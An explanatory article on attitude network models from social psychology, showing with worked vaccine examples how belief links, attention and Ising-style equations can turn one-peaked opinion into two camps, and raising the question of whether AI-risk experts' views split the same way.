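# Attitude network models, the split of opinion into two camps, and expert views on AI risk

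## Linked beliefs, consistency and the two-peaked distribution

Attitude network models are mathematical models from social psychology. They represent a person's view of a subject as a network of beliefs and feelings that influence one another. For example, someone who comes to think a medicine is safe also becomes more likely to think it is effective. The best-known models use equations from the physics of magnets. Psychologists use attitude network models to study how firmly people hold their views, why some people change their minds abruptly, and why opinion clusters around the middle on some subjects but splits into two opposed camps on others.

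The puzzle of the two camps is older than the models. The American psychologist Robert Abelson posed it in 1964, when the first mathematical models of group opinion all rested on much the same assumption. Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, describe it: when two people interact, each moves towards the other by a constant fraction of the distance between them. Put two people at 2 and 6 on a seven-point scale and let each move a quarter of the distance at every meeting. They go to 3 and 5, then to 3.5 and 4.5, and end up together at 4. Abelson wrote the same idea for a whole group in continuous time:

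dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is person i's opinion and aᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) states that everyone ends at the same opinion, whatever their starting opinions, if and only if at least one person's influence reaches all the others, directly or through other people. Most real communities meet that condition, yet studies of American communities kept finding them divided. Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome".

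Most answers since then change something about how people influence one another. Some models add stubborn people who never change their opinions, and a person who listens equally to two of them at opposite ends settles halfway between. In others, people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own, so separate clusters survive. Velásquez-Rojas and Vazquez (2018), in *Opinion dynamics in two dimensions*, simulated people who grow more extreme when they talk to someone on their own side and more moderate when they talk to someone on the other. Two extreme camps appeared even when moderating conversations were three times as likely to take effect as reinforcing ones, but every run still ended in consensus at one extreme, sometimes quickly and sometimes after a very long stalemate. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) attributes disagreement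 to incomplete sharing of information. Its simulated people would all agree if they had the same evidence, but they do not all hear the same arguments.

Flache and colleagues complain that the field has many mechanisms but little evidence about which of them operates in a given case. Attitude network models add another mechanism, which, unlike the others, operates inside the individual.

### A vaccine and three beliefs

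Suppose a parent deciding about a childhood vaccine believes that it is effective, that it is safe and that its makers tested it honestly. Her *attitude* is her whole evaluation of the vaccine. Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes*, count feelings and behaviour as parts of it alongside beliefs. A *credence* is narrower: the probability she assigns to a particular proposition, such as 0.9 that the vaccine is safe. An attitude usually has a direction, for or against, whereas a credence of 0.5 has none and may still be exactly right.

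Now a newspaper reports that the manufacturer hid some trial results. The report is an outside influence on her belief about honest testing. If she accepts it, her other two beliefs lose some of their support. She can restore the fit by doubting them as well or by deciding that the newspaper got it wrong. The discomfort that pushes her to do one or the other is *dissonance*. *Networks of Beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2024) separates potential dissonance, which exists whenever her beliefs clash, from felt dissonance, which arises only when she pays attention to the clash. A parent who never thinks about vaccines can hold contradictory beliefs about them for years without feeling any dissonance.

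Beliefs are evaluatively consistent when they all favour or all oppose the same thing, which is a weaker link than logical implication. Dalege and colleagues give the example of two inconsistent beliefs, that vaccines prevent disease and that they are dangerous. Both could be true of the same vaccine, but they conflict because one favours vaccination and the other counts against it.

Counting the possible combinations of beliefs shows how this could split a population. Three yes-or-no beliefs allow eight combinations, of which two are uniform (yes to everything or no to everything) and six are mixed. If the beliefs don't influence one another and each is as likely to be a yes as a no, about 600 out of 800 parents will hold a mixed view. Links between the beliefs make mixed views rarer. Weak links only shrink the middle group, which is still the largest because there are more mixed combinations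 than uniform ones. Strong links, in people who pay attention to them, outweigh that difference, and most parents end up at one extreme or the other. Attention and link strength together make up *consistency pressure*, and the *threshold* is the pressure at which one central peak gives way to two.

Simulations give the intuition some support. In *Opinion Polarization in Human Communities Can Emerge as a Natural Consequence*, a population starts with attitudes to two unrelated concepts spread evenly from complete condemnation to complete support. As people absorb news that connects the concepts, their attitudes drift to both extremes. *From cognitive coherence to political polarization* (2026) uses more realistic belief systems, derived from the European Social Survey, and adds social influence. Its simulated people polarize when they strive strongly for coherence, and especially when their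 belief systems differ in structure. Both results show that the mechanism can produce a split, but not that real people split for that reason.

### One peak and two

A distribution of opinion is *unimodal* if it has one peak and *bimodal* if it has two, with fewer people between them. In the invented counts below, 100 people in each of four towns rate the vaccine from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), and the average rating is 4 in every town.

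| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average distance from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A: one narrow peak | 3 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 22 | 10 | 3 | 1.02 |
| Town B: one wide peak | 10 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 17 | 13 | 10 | 1.46 |
| Town C: two moderate peaks | 2 | 16 | 28 | 8 | 28 | 16 | 2 | 1.32 |
| Town D: two extreme peaks | 24 | 19 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 19 | 24 | 2.32 |

Opinion in Town B is more spread out than in Town C, but only Town C has two camps. People use "polarized" for both conditions. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses of the term, including spread (the distance between the two most extreme people) and dispersion (the typical distance from the average). They also observe that if dispersion on a single scale is high enough, opinion must have two peaks, as in Town D. Below that point, a measure of dispersion can't be used to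 tell whether there are one or two camps. The magnet-based attitude models predict something like Town D under strong pressure and something like Town A under weak pressure.

### Correlated beliefs, divided people and the person who wavers

Evidence that beliefs correlate is easy to find, but it doesn't by itself show that people are split into two camps. Suppose 100 people say whether a vaccine is safe and whether it is effective, and each question divides them 50–50. If the answers are unrelated, 25 people say no to both, 50 say yes to one and 25 say yes to both, so the number of yeses per person peaks at one. A correlation of 0.2 changes the counts to 30, 40 and 30, still with one peak. The two ends exceed the middle only when the correlation is above one third; at 0.6, the counts are 40, 20 and 40. The one-third threshold is specific to this example. When answers lie on a continuous scale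 and jointly follow a bell curve, even a very high correlation leaves a single peak.

The town can also split into camps on each question without the answers being correlated. In that case, it divides evenly on safety and evenly on effectiveness, but knowing someone's side on one question doesn't help predict their side on the other.

Wavering is different again because it happens within one person over time. Town D could contain 49 settled opponents and 49 settled supporters, or it could contain 100 people who each swing between enthusiasm and rejection, half of whom happened to be at each end on the day of the survey. The table would look the same in both cases, but a second survey a few months later would distinguish them. Settled people would repeat their answers, while about half of the waverers would give the opposite answer, provided they swing faster than the gap between surveys.

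The equations of a magnet-like model give the probability that a single network is in a given state. To read that probability as the share of people in each camp, we must assume that people have similar networks and arrive at their states largely independently. How long a person stays in one state depends on the strength of the attitude. In *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength*, Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017) say that strong attitudes endure while weak ones fluctuate, and they trace strength to how tightly the network is connected. A person who alternates between two extremes is therefore a borderline case. Her network is connected tightly enough to create two stable positions, but not tightly enough to keep her in either.

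### From balance theory to networks of beliefs

The idea that people want their beliefs to fit together comes from Fritz Heider's balance theory (1946) and Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957). Neither Heider nor Festinger explained when a gradual increase in this desire for consistency would produce an abrupt change in opinion.

Catastrophe theory is the mathematics of how smooth changes in causes can produce sudden effects. In the 1970s the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied it to behaviour. His best-known example was a dog that is both frightened and enraged. When fear and rage are both high, the intermediate responses disappear, and the dog either attacks or flees. This pattern is described by a shape called the cusp, which has one stable state in one region and two in another. In 1994 Bibb Latané and Andrzej Nowak applied the idea to attitudes, proposing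 that an attitude behaves like a continuous scale in people who care little about the subject and like a pair of categories in people who care a great deal. The cusp can fit a sudden jump, but it does not identify the parts of the mind that produce it.

The Causal Attitude Network model, which Dalege and colleagues published in 2016, treats an attitude as a network of reactions that affect one another. Psychologists had long known that favourable answers about a subject tend to go together. The standard formal explanation was a *latent variable*, an unobserved general attitude that causes all the answers, which have no direct effect on one another. Dalege and colleagues thought this implausible for attitudes because, for example, judging snakes dangerous makes people afraid of them. They also wanted a model that researchers could fit to questionnaire data, which was not possible with earlier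 simulations of linked beliefs.

The comparison between attitudes and magnets comes from the Ising model, a physicist's model of atoms that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours, while heat disturbs the alignment. In *Complex Systems Research in Psychology*, van der Maas (2024) points out that no single atom in a magnet is magnetic in the relevant sense, and that magnetism emerges from the interactions. The same equations apply when beliefs take the place of atoms. *Nuclear energy acceptance in Poland*, for instance, codes beliefs that support nuclear energy as +1 and beliefs that oppose it as −1, and estimates how strongly the belief that it is a good investment aligns with the belief that it is safe. *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions* (2017) treats low temperature as strong pressure for consistency, which makes beliefs correlate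 more highly.

In 2018 *The Attitudinal Entropy (AE) Framework as a General Theory of Individual Attitudes* proposed a source for that pressure. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and the framework treats inconsistency and instability in an attitude as signs of it. Thinking about a subject lowers the entropy. Attention therefore acts like cooling, so the more a person thinks about the vaccine, the more consistent her beliefs about it become.

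The next step was to connect many such people. In the Hierarchical Ising Opinion Model of van der Maas, Dalege and Waldorp (2020), in *The polarization within and across individuals*, each person is a small network within a larger network of people. The model approximates each person's network with a cusp, which links the new models to Zeeman's. Each person's overall opinion is the average of the nodes in their network, as *Consensus Formation Among Mobile Agents in Networks of Heterogeneous Interaction Venues* (2023) explains, and other people act on that opinion as an external influence. Above a critical level of attention, the opinion shows *hysteresis*: it holds while the evidence turns against it, then jumps, and does not jump back at the same point. This offers an answer to Abelson. People can influence one another towards agreement, as in his equation, and still end up in two camps,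 because attentive individuals have no stable middle position to move to. Van der Maas and colleagues called their paper "just a first attempt". Hoffstadt, Smal and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor* that nobody had yet systematically studied the model's central assumption, that involvement leads to extreme and polarized attitudes.

Networks of Beliefs theory (2024) distinguishes a person's own beliefs, her beliefs about what others think, and what those others actually think. Conflicts can arise among her own beliefs, between her beliefs and those she attributes to her friends, or between what she thinks her friends believe and what they actually believe. She may attend closely to one kind of conflict and ignore the others. Dalege and colleagues tested parts of the theory in two American surveys, of 973 and 669 people. Discomfort over one's own conflicting beliefs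 and discomfort over disagreement with friends were distinct but moderately related. The evidence for the third kind of discomfort, over misjudging what friends believe, was less reliable.

### The question about AI experts

Psychologists built these models for subjects such as vaccines and voting, where people take sides. Experts on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about questions that are also connected, such as takeoff, alignment difficulty and agency, but they often express their views as credences. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, which researchers describe by its speed and continuity. *Alignment difficulty* is how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. *Agency* is the degree to which AI systems pursue their own goals rather than only carrying out instructions as tools.

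An expert who expects a fast takeoff has some reason to think alignment is harder, since there would be less time to correct mistakes. An expert who expects AI to remain a tool has some reason to think it is easier. Such links could make the three beliefs correlate without dividing experts into camps. The rules of probability require an expert's credences to be consistent with each other, but don't require any of them to be near 0 or 1. Is the pressure for consistency among these beliefs strong enough to split experts into two opposite camps, or do their credences form a single broad peak?

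## How to write the model: beliefs, links, energy and pressure

The parent deciding about a vaccine may have dozens of thoughts about it. A researcher who models her attitude first has to choose which of them become *nodes*, the points of the network. In the Causal Attitude Network model, nodes are evaluative reactions, meaning beliefs, feelings and actions that count for or against something. Dalege and colleagues applied the model to a national survey from the 1984 American presidential election. The survey asked people whether sixteen phrases, such as "is fair", described each candidate and whether he had ever made them feel any of seven emotions. The researchers dropped "is religious", because it isn't clear whether that counts for or against a candidate, and used the other 22 answers as nodes.

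Leaving out a belief does more damage in a network model than leaving out a question does in an ordinary questionnaire. If a single underlying attitude caused all the answers, a missing question would only make the measurement noisier. In a network, each belief has its own effects, so leaving one out removes a cause from the model. It is also hard to say where a network ends. A voter's attitudes to a candidate and to the candidate's party could be one network or two, and Dalege and colleagues suggest asking about both and checking whether the answers form separate clusters.

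### Scoring the answers

The simplest models allow only yes and no, scored +1 and −1. Scoring them 1 and 0 makes a different assumption about people, as *The Theoretical and Statistical Ising Model* (Finnemann, Borsboom and colleagues, 2021) explains. The model multiplies the scores of linked beliefs. Two noes scored −1 multiply to +1, just as two yeses do, so agreeing on no is as stable as agreeing on yes. Two noes scored 0 multiply to 0, so only agreement on yes has any effect. Scoring with 1 and 0 may suit symptoms of depression, since the absence of one symptom need not cause the absence of another. Finnemann and colleagues prefer ±1 for political attitudes. With 1/0 scoring, positive links and no outside influence, stronger links would gather everyone at yes rather than split them into two camps.

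Surveys often offer more than two answers. The 1984 survey had four, from "extremely well" to "not well at all", and the researchers merged the top two into yes and the bottom two into no. This put people who answered "quite well" and "not too well" on opposite sides, although their answers were one step apart. The later Networks of Beliefs theory avoids this problem by letting a belief take any value from −1 to 1, though its simulations divide that range into seven steps.

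### Links and outside influence

A link stands for mutual influence between two beliefs, and its *weight*, ω, gives the strength and sign of that influence. The parent's belief that the vaccine is effective has a positive link to her belief that it is safe, because accepting one makes her more inclined to accept the other. "Effective" and "unnatural" might have a negative link. Some links are clearly causal, like the one from danger to fear in the snake example, while others come from the tendency to make similar judgements consistent.

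Links can differ in strength. If all of a person's beliefs about a politician aligned, they would be consistent but often wrong, since a politician can be both kind and incompetent. Dalege and colleagues therefore expect tight clusters of similar beliefs with a few connections between clusters, called a *small-world* network. On an index where values above 1 indicate this pattern, the 1984 networks scored 1.16 for Ronald Reagan and 1.25 for Walter Mondale. Random networks of the same size reached 1.13 and 1.19, so the evidence for the pattern is modest.

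Negative links alone do not prevent a split into two camps. If we replace "unnatural" with "natural" and reverse the answers, its negative link to "effective" becomes positive. Conflicting links can prevent the split. Suppose that "effective" supports "safe" and "safe" supports "natural", but the parent also thinks that nothing natural is effective. No set of answers satisfies all three links. If the links are equally strong, six of the eight possible combinations satisfy two links each and tie for the best fit, so strengthening the links does not push her towards one of two opposite positions. A network is *balanced* if at least one combination satisfies every link, and a clean split into two extremes requires a balanced or nearly balanced network.

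*Outside influence*, τ, is whatever favours one answer on a belief regardless of a person's other beliefs. The newspaper report about hidden trial results is an example. Dalege, Haslbeck and Marsman (2022), in *Idealized Modeling of Psychological Dynamics*, also include a person's dispositions, since a trusting person leans towards thinking a new acquaintance is honest before seeing any evidence. Networks of Beliefs adds moral values, because they affect opinions about vaccines but opinions about vaccines hardly affect them, at least in the short run. By that test a newspaper is a borderline case, because if the parent picks one that shares her view of vaccines, her beliefs partly determine the evidence that reaches her.

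### Energy and probability

With these choices made, each combination of beliefs has an energy:

H = −Σᵢ τᵢbᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ ωᵢⱼbᵢbⱼ

Here bᵢ is the score of belief i, τᵢ is the outside influence on it, and ωᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between beliefs i and j. The first sum lowers the energy when a belief agrees with the outside influence. The second lowers the energy when two positively linked beliefs have the same sign, or two negatively linked beliefs have opposite signs. The minus signs are a convention from physics, where low-energy states are stable. In psychological terms, high energy is potential dissonance.

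The notation i<j means that each pair of beliefs counts once. Published versions of the formula are not always clear about this, but the worked figures in the 2016 paper are correct only if pairs are counted this way. Counting each pair twice would halve the link weight at which opinion splits, so it is worth checking how each paper counts pairs before comparing their numbers. Dalege and colleagues call τ a "threshold", but this is unrelated to the threshold between one peak and two.

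The probability of finding a person in a particular combination b is

P(b) = exp(−βH(b)) / Z

where β is attention and Z is the sum of exp(−βH) over all the combinations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is zero, every combination is equally likely, however much its beliefs clash. As β grows, the lowest-energy combinations take a larger share. Three yes-or-no beliefs give eight combinations to add up in Z. Twenty give more than a million, and beyond about that number Finnemann and colleagues regard the exact sum as impractical, so researchers simulate the network instead.

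The original Causal Attitude Network model had no β, which amounts to setting it to 1. Its main example is an imaginary voter, Bob, who considers Barack Obama competent, intelligent and a good leader. All three links have a weight of 0.5, and the outside influence on each belief is 0.3 in Obama's favour. An attack on Obama's competence then changes the influence on that belief to −0.3. Dalege and colleagues calculate that Bob's most likely state is still yes to all three, with a probability of 0.44, followed by no to all three, at 0.24. The probability that he gives up only the belief in Obama's competence is 0.11, so if he gives up that belief, he will probably give up the others too. The probability that Bob ends up doubting Obama's competence falls from 0.62 with weak links of 0.1 to 0.38 with strong links of 1.

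### How one belief changes

The probability formula gives the long-run share of time that a person spends in each combination. To follow her from moment to moment, a simulation picks one belief at random, works out how much the energy would change if that belief flipped, and flips it with probability

P(flip) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔH))

where ΔH is the energy after the flip minus the energy before it. A flip that would raise the energy has a probability below one half, and one that would lower it has a probability above one half. With no attention the probability is exactly one half in every case, so the belief changes at random. Physicists call this procedure *Glauber dynamics*.

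The rule uses only the belief's own links and the outside influence on it, so the parent can get stuck in a state that no single change would improve, even though changing several beliefs together would. Dalege and colleagues found that in the Networks of Beliefs model this usually happens when attention is very high, and that the network leaves such a state only if attention drops for a while.

Orr, Teti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Note*, using known results for a simplified network, that persuading a person to reverse one belief has almost no lasting effect if their beliefs are already at or near a stable state, because the other beliefs soon pull it back. A single change matters only if the network is far from a stable state. They compare this with an earlier simulation based on the Reagan data, in which researchers pushed either the best-connected belief or the worst-connected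 one. The total score differed by about 2 points between the two conditions, while individual results had a standard deviation of about 8. The simulation gives some support to the idea that central beliefs matter more, but Orr and colleagues caution that its network came from one survey of one population.

When beliefs are graded, the update compares the current value with every other value the belief could take. Two positively linked beliefs that both stand at 0.5 agree perfectly, but their product is only 0.25. If both moved to 1, the product would be 1 and the energy would be lower. The formula therefore favours extreme agreement over moderate agreement, an effect that can't be seen when answers are only yes or no. Dalege and colleagues defend this by arguing that an extreme belief is less ambiguous and so serves the need for consistency better. It is much less obvious that extreme values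 should be favoured when the beliefs are probabilities, and other energy functions do not have this property.

### Why attention works like cold

Physicists write β for inverse temperature, so a high β means a cold magnet whose atoms line up. *The Attitudinal Entropy (AE) Framework as a General Theory of Individual Attitudes* uses β to represent attention. In the model, a person who cares about an issue is therefore cold, while a person whose answers change from day to day is hot. This is the opposite of everyday language, where we call an argument heated when people care about it.

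The psychological reason is that inferring one belief from another takes thought. The more the parent thinks about the vaccine, the more of these inferences she makes and the more any clash between her beliefs matters. This fits older experiments in which merely thinking about a subject made people's attitudes more extreme. That effect follows from the framework's assumptions.

Survey evidence is consistent with this. In the larger of the two Networks of Beliefs surveys, participants who said it was important to them that their beliefs did not conflict had a more two-peaked distribution of views on genetically modified food. They also changed their minds less after reading educational material about it. But these self-reports measure attention only roughly, and people may come to value consistency because their views are already extreme.

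Attention multiplies the whole energy, so each link enters the probabilities as βω and each outside influence as βτ. Doubling attention has exactly the same effect as doubling every ω and every τ. (Dalege and colleagues make this point in the Networks of Beliefs paper, but their numerical example has a slip: weights of 1 with attention of 0.1 are equivalent to weights of 0.1 with attention of 1, not to weights of 10.) If all the links are equal and there is no outside influence, the only quantity left is the product

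K = βω

which is the consistency pressure. A parent with weak links who thinks about vaccines constantly has the same probabilities as one with strong links who thinks about them occasionally.

This makes it hard to tell which of the two caused a split. Dalege and colleagues describe a study of the American presidential elections from 1980 to 2012 that grouped voters by their interest in the campaigns and estimated networks for both main candidates in each election. In all 18 comparisons, the most interested voters had a more tightly connected network than average. The researchers took this as evidence of stronger links, but more attention to the same links would produce the same pattern. Finnemann and colleagues note that β usually can't be estimated separately when a model is fitted to survey data, except by comparing several groups.

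Attention also multiplies outside influence, so it need not divide people. Finnemann and colleagues observe that when the evidence is strong compared with the links, a higher β brings beliefs into line with the evidence rather than with each other. If that evidence points everyone in the same direction, more attention leads them into one camp.

### Three beliefs, worked by hand

This example uses the same three beliefs about the vaccine as before: that it is effective, safe and honestly tested. Each answer counts as +1 or −1, the three links have the same positive weight ω, and there is no outside influence. The calculation below applies the two formulas to this example and does not come from a published study.

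If a parent answers yes to everything, each of the three pairs has a product of +1, so H = −3ω. The same is true if she answers no to everything. In a mixed combination one belief disagrees with the other two. One pair then has a product of +1 and two pairs have −1, so H = +ω. A uniform combination therefore has a relative weight of exp(3K) and a mixed one has exp(−K). There are two uniform combinations and six mixed ones, which gives

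Z = 2exp(3K) + 6exp(−K)

A parent's three scores add up to −3, −1, 1 or 3. Only one combination of scores gives −3 and only one gives 3, but three combinations give −1 and three give 1.

| Sum of scores | Combinations | Energy | Probability at K = 0 | at K ≈ 0.27 | at K = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (all no) | 1 | −3ω | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| −1 (one yes) | 3 | +ω | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
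| 1 (two yes) | 3 | +ω | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 3 (all yes) | 1 | −3ω | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Of the 800 parents in the earlier count, the number with mixed views falls from 600 to 400 when K is about 0.27, and to about 123 when K is 0.7. The distribution of sums is flat when each uniform combination is exactly three times as likely as each mixed one, because there are three times as many ways to reach a middle sum. This happens when exp(4K) = 3, or K = (ln 3)/4 ≈ 0.27. As the pressure rises past this threshold, the most common sums shift from the middle to the two ends. The figure applies only to three equally linked beliefs, and larger networks have different thresholds.

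The correlation between any two beliefs is one third at K ≈ 0.27 and about 0.79 at K = 0.7. One third is also the correlation at which the two-question example in the previous section went from one peak to two.

We can use the same figures to calculate the entropy in the Attitudinal Entropy framework. Measured in bits, entropy is roughly how many yes-or-no questions a stranger would need to ask, on average, to work out a parent's combination of answers. With no pressure it is 3 bits, because all eight combinations are equally likely. It is about 2.8 at K ≈ 0.27 and 1.9 at K = 0.7. It can't fall below 1, however strong the pressure, because the stranger still has to find out which camp the parent is in.

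The update rule shows how firmly people stay in those camps. At K = 0.7, a parent with one answer that differs from the other two has a 94% chance of changing it to match when she next reconsiders it. A parent who answers yes to everything has a 6% chance of changing an answer each time she reconsiders one, so her first change comes after about 17 reconsiderations on average. But after about a third of these first changes, she reaches no on everything before she returns to yes on everything. With only three beliefs, a population can therefore have two clear peaks even though its members cross between them fairly often.

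Dalege, Haslbeck and Marsman note that the model is *ergodic*, which means that following one person for an unlimited time gives the same distribution as surveying a very large number of identical people once. In their simulations of ten-node networks at low temperature, the distribution across the population had two peaks, and a single network moved back and forth between them. In large networks under strong pressure, however, a move from one peak to the other can take far longer than any study lasts.

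### Where the link weights come from

Researchers can't observe the parent's link weights ω directly, so they usually estimate link weights from how the answers of many people go together. The standard method for yes-or-no answers, which Finnemann and colleagues describe, uses logistic regression to predict each belief from all the others. A link between safety and effectiveness then means that answers about the two go together even among people who gave the same answers to everything else. Each link gets two estimates, one from each belief's regression. The method averages them if both differ from zero and otherwise removes the link.

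It also shrinks all the estimates towards zero, which reduces the number of false links but can delete weak real ones. When Finnemann and colleagues tested it on 1,000 simulated responses from a known network with six nodes, it missed two links and produced no false ones. So a missing link may mean that two beliefs don't influence each other or that the sample was too small to detect the link. The usual software scores answers 1 and 0 instead of ±1, which makes every link weight four times as large. The pressure of 0.27 in the three-belief example would appear as about 1.1.

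The method also estimates the product of attention and link weight as an average over a group, and that average may not describe anyone in it. Suppose that safety and effectiveness are linked with a pressure of 0.6 in half of the parents and not linked at all in the other half. A survey of everyone would give a pressure of about 0.28. To learn about one person's links, researchers would have to question her repeatedly and see which beliefs change together, as Dalege and colleagues propose in the 2016 paper. Even a correct estimate for the group shows only that the answers are correlated, which could have a cause other than mutual influence.

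A different approach is to ask how links form. In the Causal Attitude Network model, an attitude starts with one or two reactions, and new ones link to reactions that are similar or already well connected. Links are also supposed to grow stronger the more a person thinks about the subject, but the model's equations treat the link weights as fixed.

*The Learning Ising Attitude Model (LIAM)* lets the links change through *Hebbian learning*, a rule from neuroscience by which nodes that are often in the same state become more strongly connected. In its simplest form, each time the parent thinks about the vaccine, the link between two beliefs changes by a small amount proportional to bᵢbⱼ. It rises if she holds both beliefs or rejects both, and falls if she holds only one. If she pays no attention, agreements and disagreements cancel out and the links do not grow on average. In the three-belief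 example at K ≈ 0.27, the product bᵢbⱼ averages one third, so the links grow. At K = 0.7 it averages 0.79, and the links grow more than twice as fast if she thinks about the vaccine equally often. Unless something such as forgetting limits the process, stronger links increase the pressure, which makes the links grow faster.

The model is mainly meant to explain why attitude networks should be balanced, which the earlier theory had assumed. In the model, high attention combined with Hebbian learning makes networks evolve towards balance. The example of conflicting links suggests how this happens. When the parent can't satisfy all three links, she most often violates the weakest, and each violation weakens it further until it disappears or changes sign. Outside dispositions can also change with experience, and unstable attitudes can attract attention, which then helps to stabilize them. These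 results have not yet been shown in people. If they do hold for people, consistency pressure should depend on how long someone has thought about a subject as well as how closely they are attending to it now, and it should be strongest in those who have thought about it longest.

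## How to find the pressure at which one peak becomes two

Adding up every combination, as in the three-belief example, is impractical for large networks and would not show why the shape changes. Physicists instead use a shortcut called the *mean-field approximation*. They follow one belief and treat each of its neighbours as if it had the average score.

### One belief and the average of the others

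Each linked belief pushes the parent's belief that the vaccine is safe by its own score times the link weight, and outside influence adds τ. If all the linked beliefs had the average score m, the total push would be Jm + τ, where J is the sum of that belief's link weights. In a network of ten beliefs, each linked to the other nine with a weight of 0.4, J is 3.6.

A yes then has an energy of −(Jm + τ) and a no has an energy of +(Jm + τ). Putting these into the probability formula gives the belief's average score, which is the probability of a yes minus the probability of a no:

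P(yes) − P(no) = tanh(β(Jm + τ))

The function tanh (hyperbolic tangent) is an S-shaped curve. It is almost equal to its input near zero and flattens out at 1 and −1. Since the safety belief is just like the others, its average must also be m:

m = tanh(β(Jm + τ))

Finnemann and colleagues derive this equation in an appendix, but they first leave out the outside influence and then add it back outside the term that β multiplies. Attention would then not amplify evidence, which conflicts with their own energy formula, so the equation above follows the energy formula.

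Suppose there is no outside evidence and some accident tilts the parent's beliefs slightly towards yes, to an average of 0.01. If βJ is 0.5, the equation turns 0.01 into 0.005, then 0.0025, and the tilt dies away. If βJ is 2, it turns 0.01 into 0.02, then 0.04, then 0.08, and the average keeps climbing until it settles at 0.96. A tilt towards no would end at −0.96 in the same way. Near zero, each round multiplies the tilt by βJ, so the neutral position holds when βJ is below 1 and gives way when it is above 1. The mean-field threshold is therefore

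βJ = 1

In a fully linked network of n beliefs with equal weights, J is (n − 1)ω, so the threshold for consistency pressure is K = 1/(n − 1). The new positions move away from the centre quickly. At βJ = 1.1, 10% above the threshold, they are at ±0.50, which means three quarters of a person's beliefs are on one side.

A simulation by Finnemann and colleagues gives a rough check. Their network had 40 nodes with about four links each and an average weight of about 1, so J is about 4 and the threshold should be near β = 0.25. The change came at about 0.225. To their knowledge, nobody had yet measured such a critical point for any social or psychological phenomenon.

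### How long an opinion survives contrary evidence

A parent who supports the vaccine and whose βJ is 2 has an average score of 0.96 without any evidence. If bad news slowly accumulates and bears equally on all her beliefs, her average is still 0.91 when βτ reaches −0.3. At −0.5 it is 0.80, so she still answers yes to nine questions in ten. Just past −0.53 the supportive position disappears, and her average drops from 0.71 to −0.99. If the news then improves, she stays opposed until βτ rises above 0.53.

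The limit comes from the slope of the curve. A position is stable only if a small push away from it shrinks in the next round, which requires βJ(1 − m²) to be below 1. At βJ = 2 this fails when m falls to √½, or about 0.71. Putting that value back into the mean-field equation gives the evidence at the edge:

βτ = 2 × 0.71 − artanh(0.71) ≈ 0.53

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. To get a sense of how much evidence this is, consider a belief with no links at all. The same evidence would make it a no 74% of the time.

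| βJ | Stable average scores without evidence | Contrary βτ that ends the opinion | The same evidence as a share of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none needed | 0% |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 0.21 | 14% |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.53 | 27% |
| 3 | ±0.99 | 1.30 | 43% |

The last column matters because attention amplifies evidence as well as links. The opinion's resistance still grows faster than the effect of the evidence. If the links stay the same and attention doubles, raising βJ from 1.5 to 3, it takes about three times as much raw evidence τ to change the person's mind.

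A less attentive parent has no point at which her attitude suddenly jumps. With the same links and the same evidence but a quarter of the attention, her βJ is 0.5. When the attentive parent is about to jump, the less attentive one has already moved gradually to about −0.25, mildly against the vaccine. If the news improves, she will move back gradually too.

Both kinds of behaviour fit on Zeeman's cusp, with evidence along one axis and attention along the other. The region with two stable opinions is a wedge that opens at βJ = 1 around the line of balanced evidence, and a person who crosses it changes opinion only at the far side. Close to the threshold, the opinion changes at a rate of roughly

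βτ + (βJ − 1)m − m³/3

which has the same cubic form as the cusp. Zeeman's account had to assume this shape for fear and rage. Here it follows from the links between beliefs.

Real networks will usually jump from one position to the other earlier than the formula suggests, because a random run of changed answers can move a person while her old position is still stable. In the 40-node network at β = 2, the formula gives two stable positions for outside influences between about −2.9 and 2.9, but Finnemann and colleagues found both only between about −1.5 and 1.5.

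### The correlation at which the sum of answers splits

The threshold can be restated as a correlation between answers, which a survey can measure, unlike βJ. This works if all the links are equal, the answers are yes or no and the evidence is balanced, because each level of pressure then produces a specific correlation. For three beliefs, the correlation at the threshold was one third.

The same count for five beliefs gives 20 combinations with a three-to-two split, 10 with a four-to-one split and 2 that are unanimous. Four-to-one splits become as common as three-to-two splits when exp(4K) = 2, or K ≈ 0.17, where the correlation between any two beliefs is 2/7, or about 0.29. With slightly more pressure, the two peaks are at one and four yeses. They don't move to zero and five yeses until K is about 0.20 and the correlation about 0.35, so a population can have two camps before most of its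 members give the same answer on all five beliefs.

| Number of beliefs | K at which the sum gets two peaks | Mean-field estimate of K | Correlation at the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.18 |

The mean-field estimate is nearly double the true value for three beliefs and about 10% too high for twenty. The correlation needed to split one peak into two falls as the number of questions grows, because a weak tendency to agree adds up over many pairs. Twenty questions form 190 pairs, so a correlation that most survey researchers would call weak is enough.

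These figures hold only if the beliefs influence one another as they do in the model. If the answers followed a bell curve, the same correlation would still produce a single peak. The conversion also fails if the links are unequal. For example, ten beliefs in two unconnected clusters of five behave like two small networks rather than one large one.

### Graded answers need more pressure

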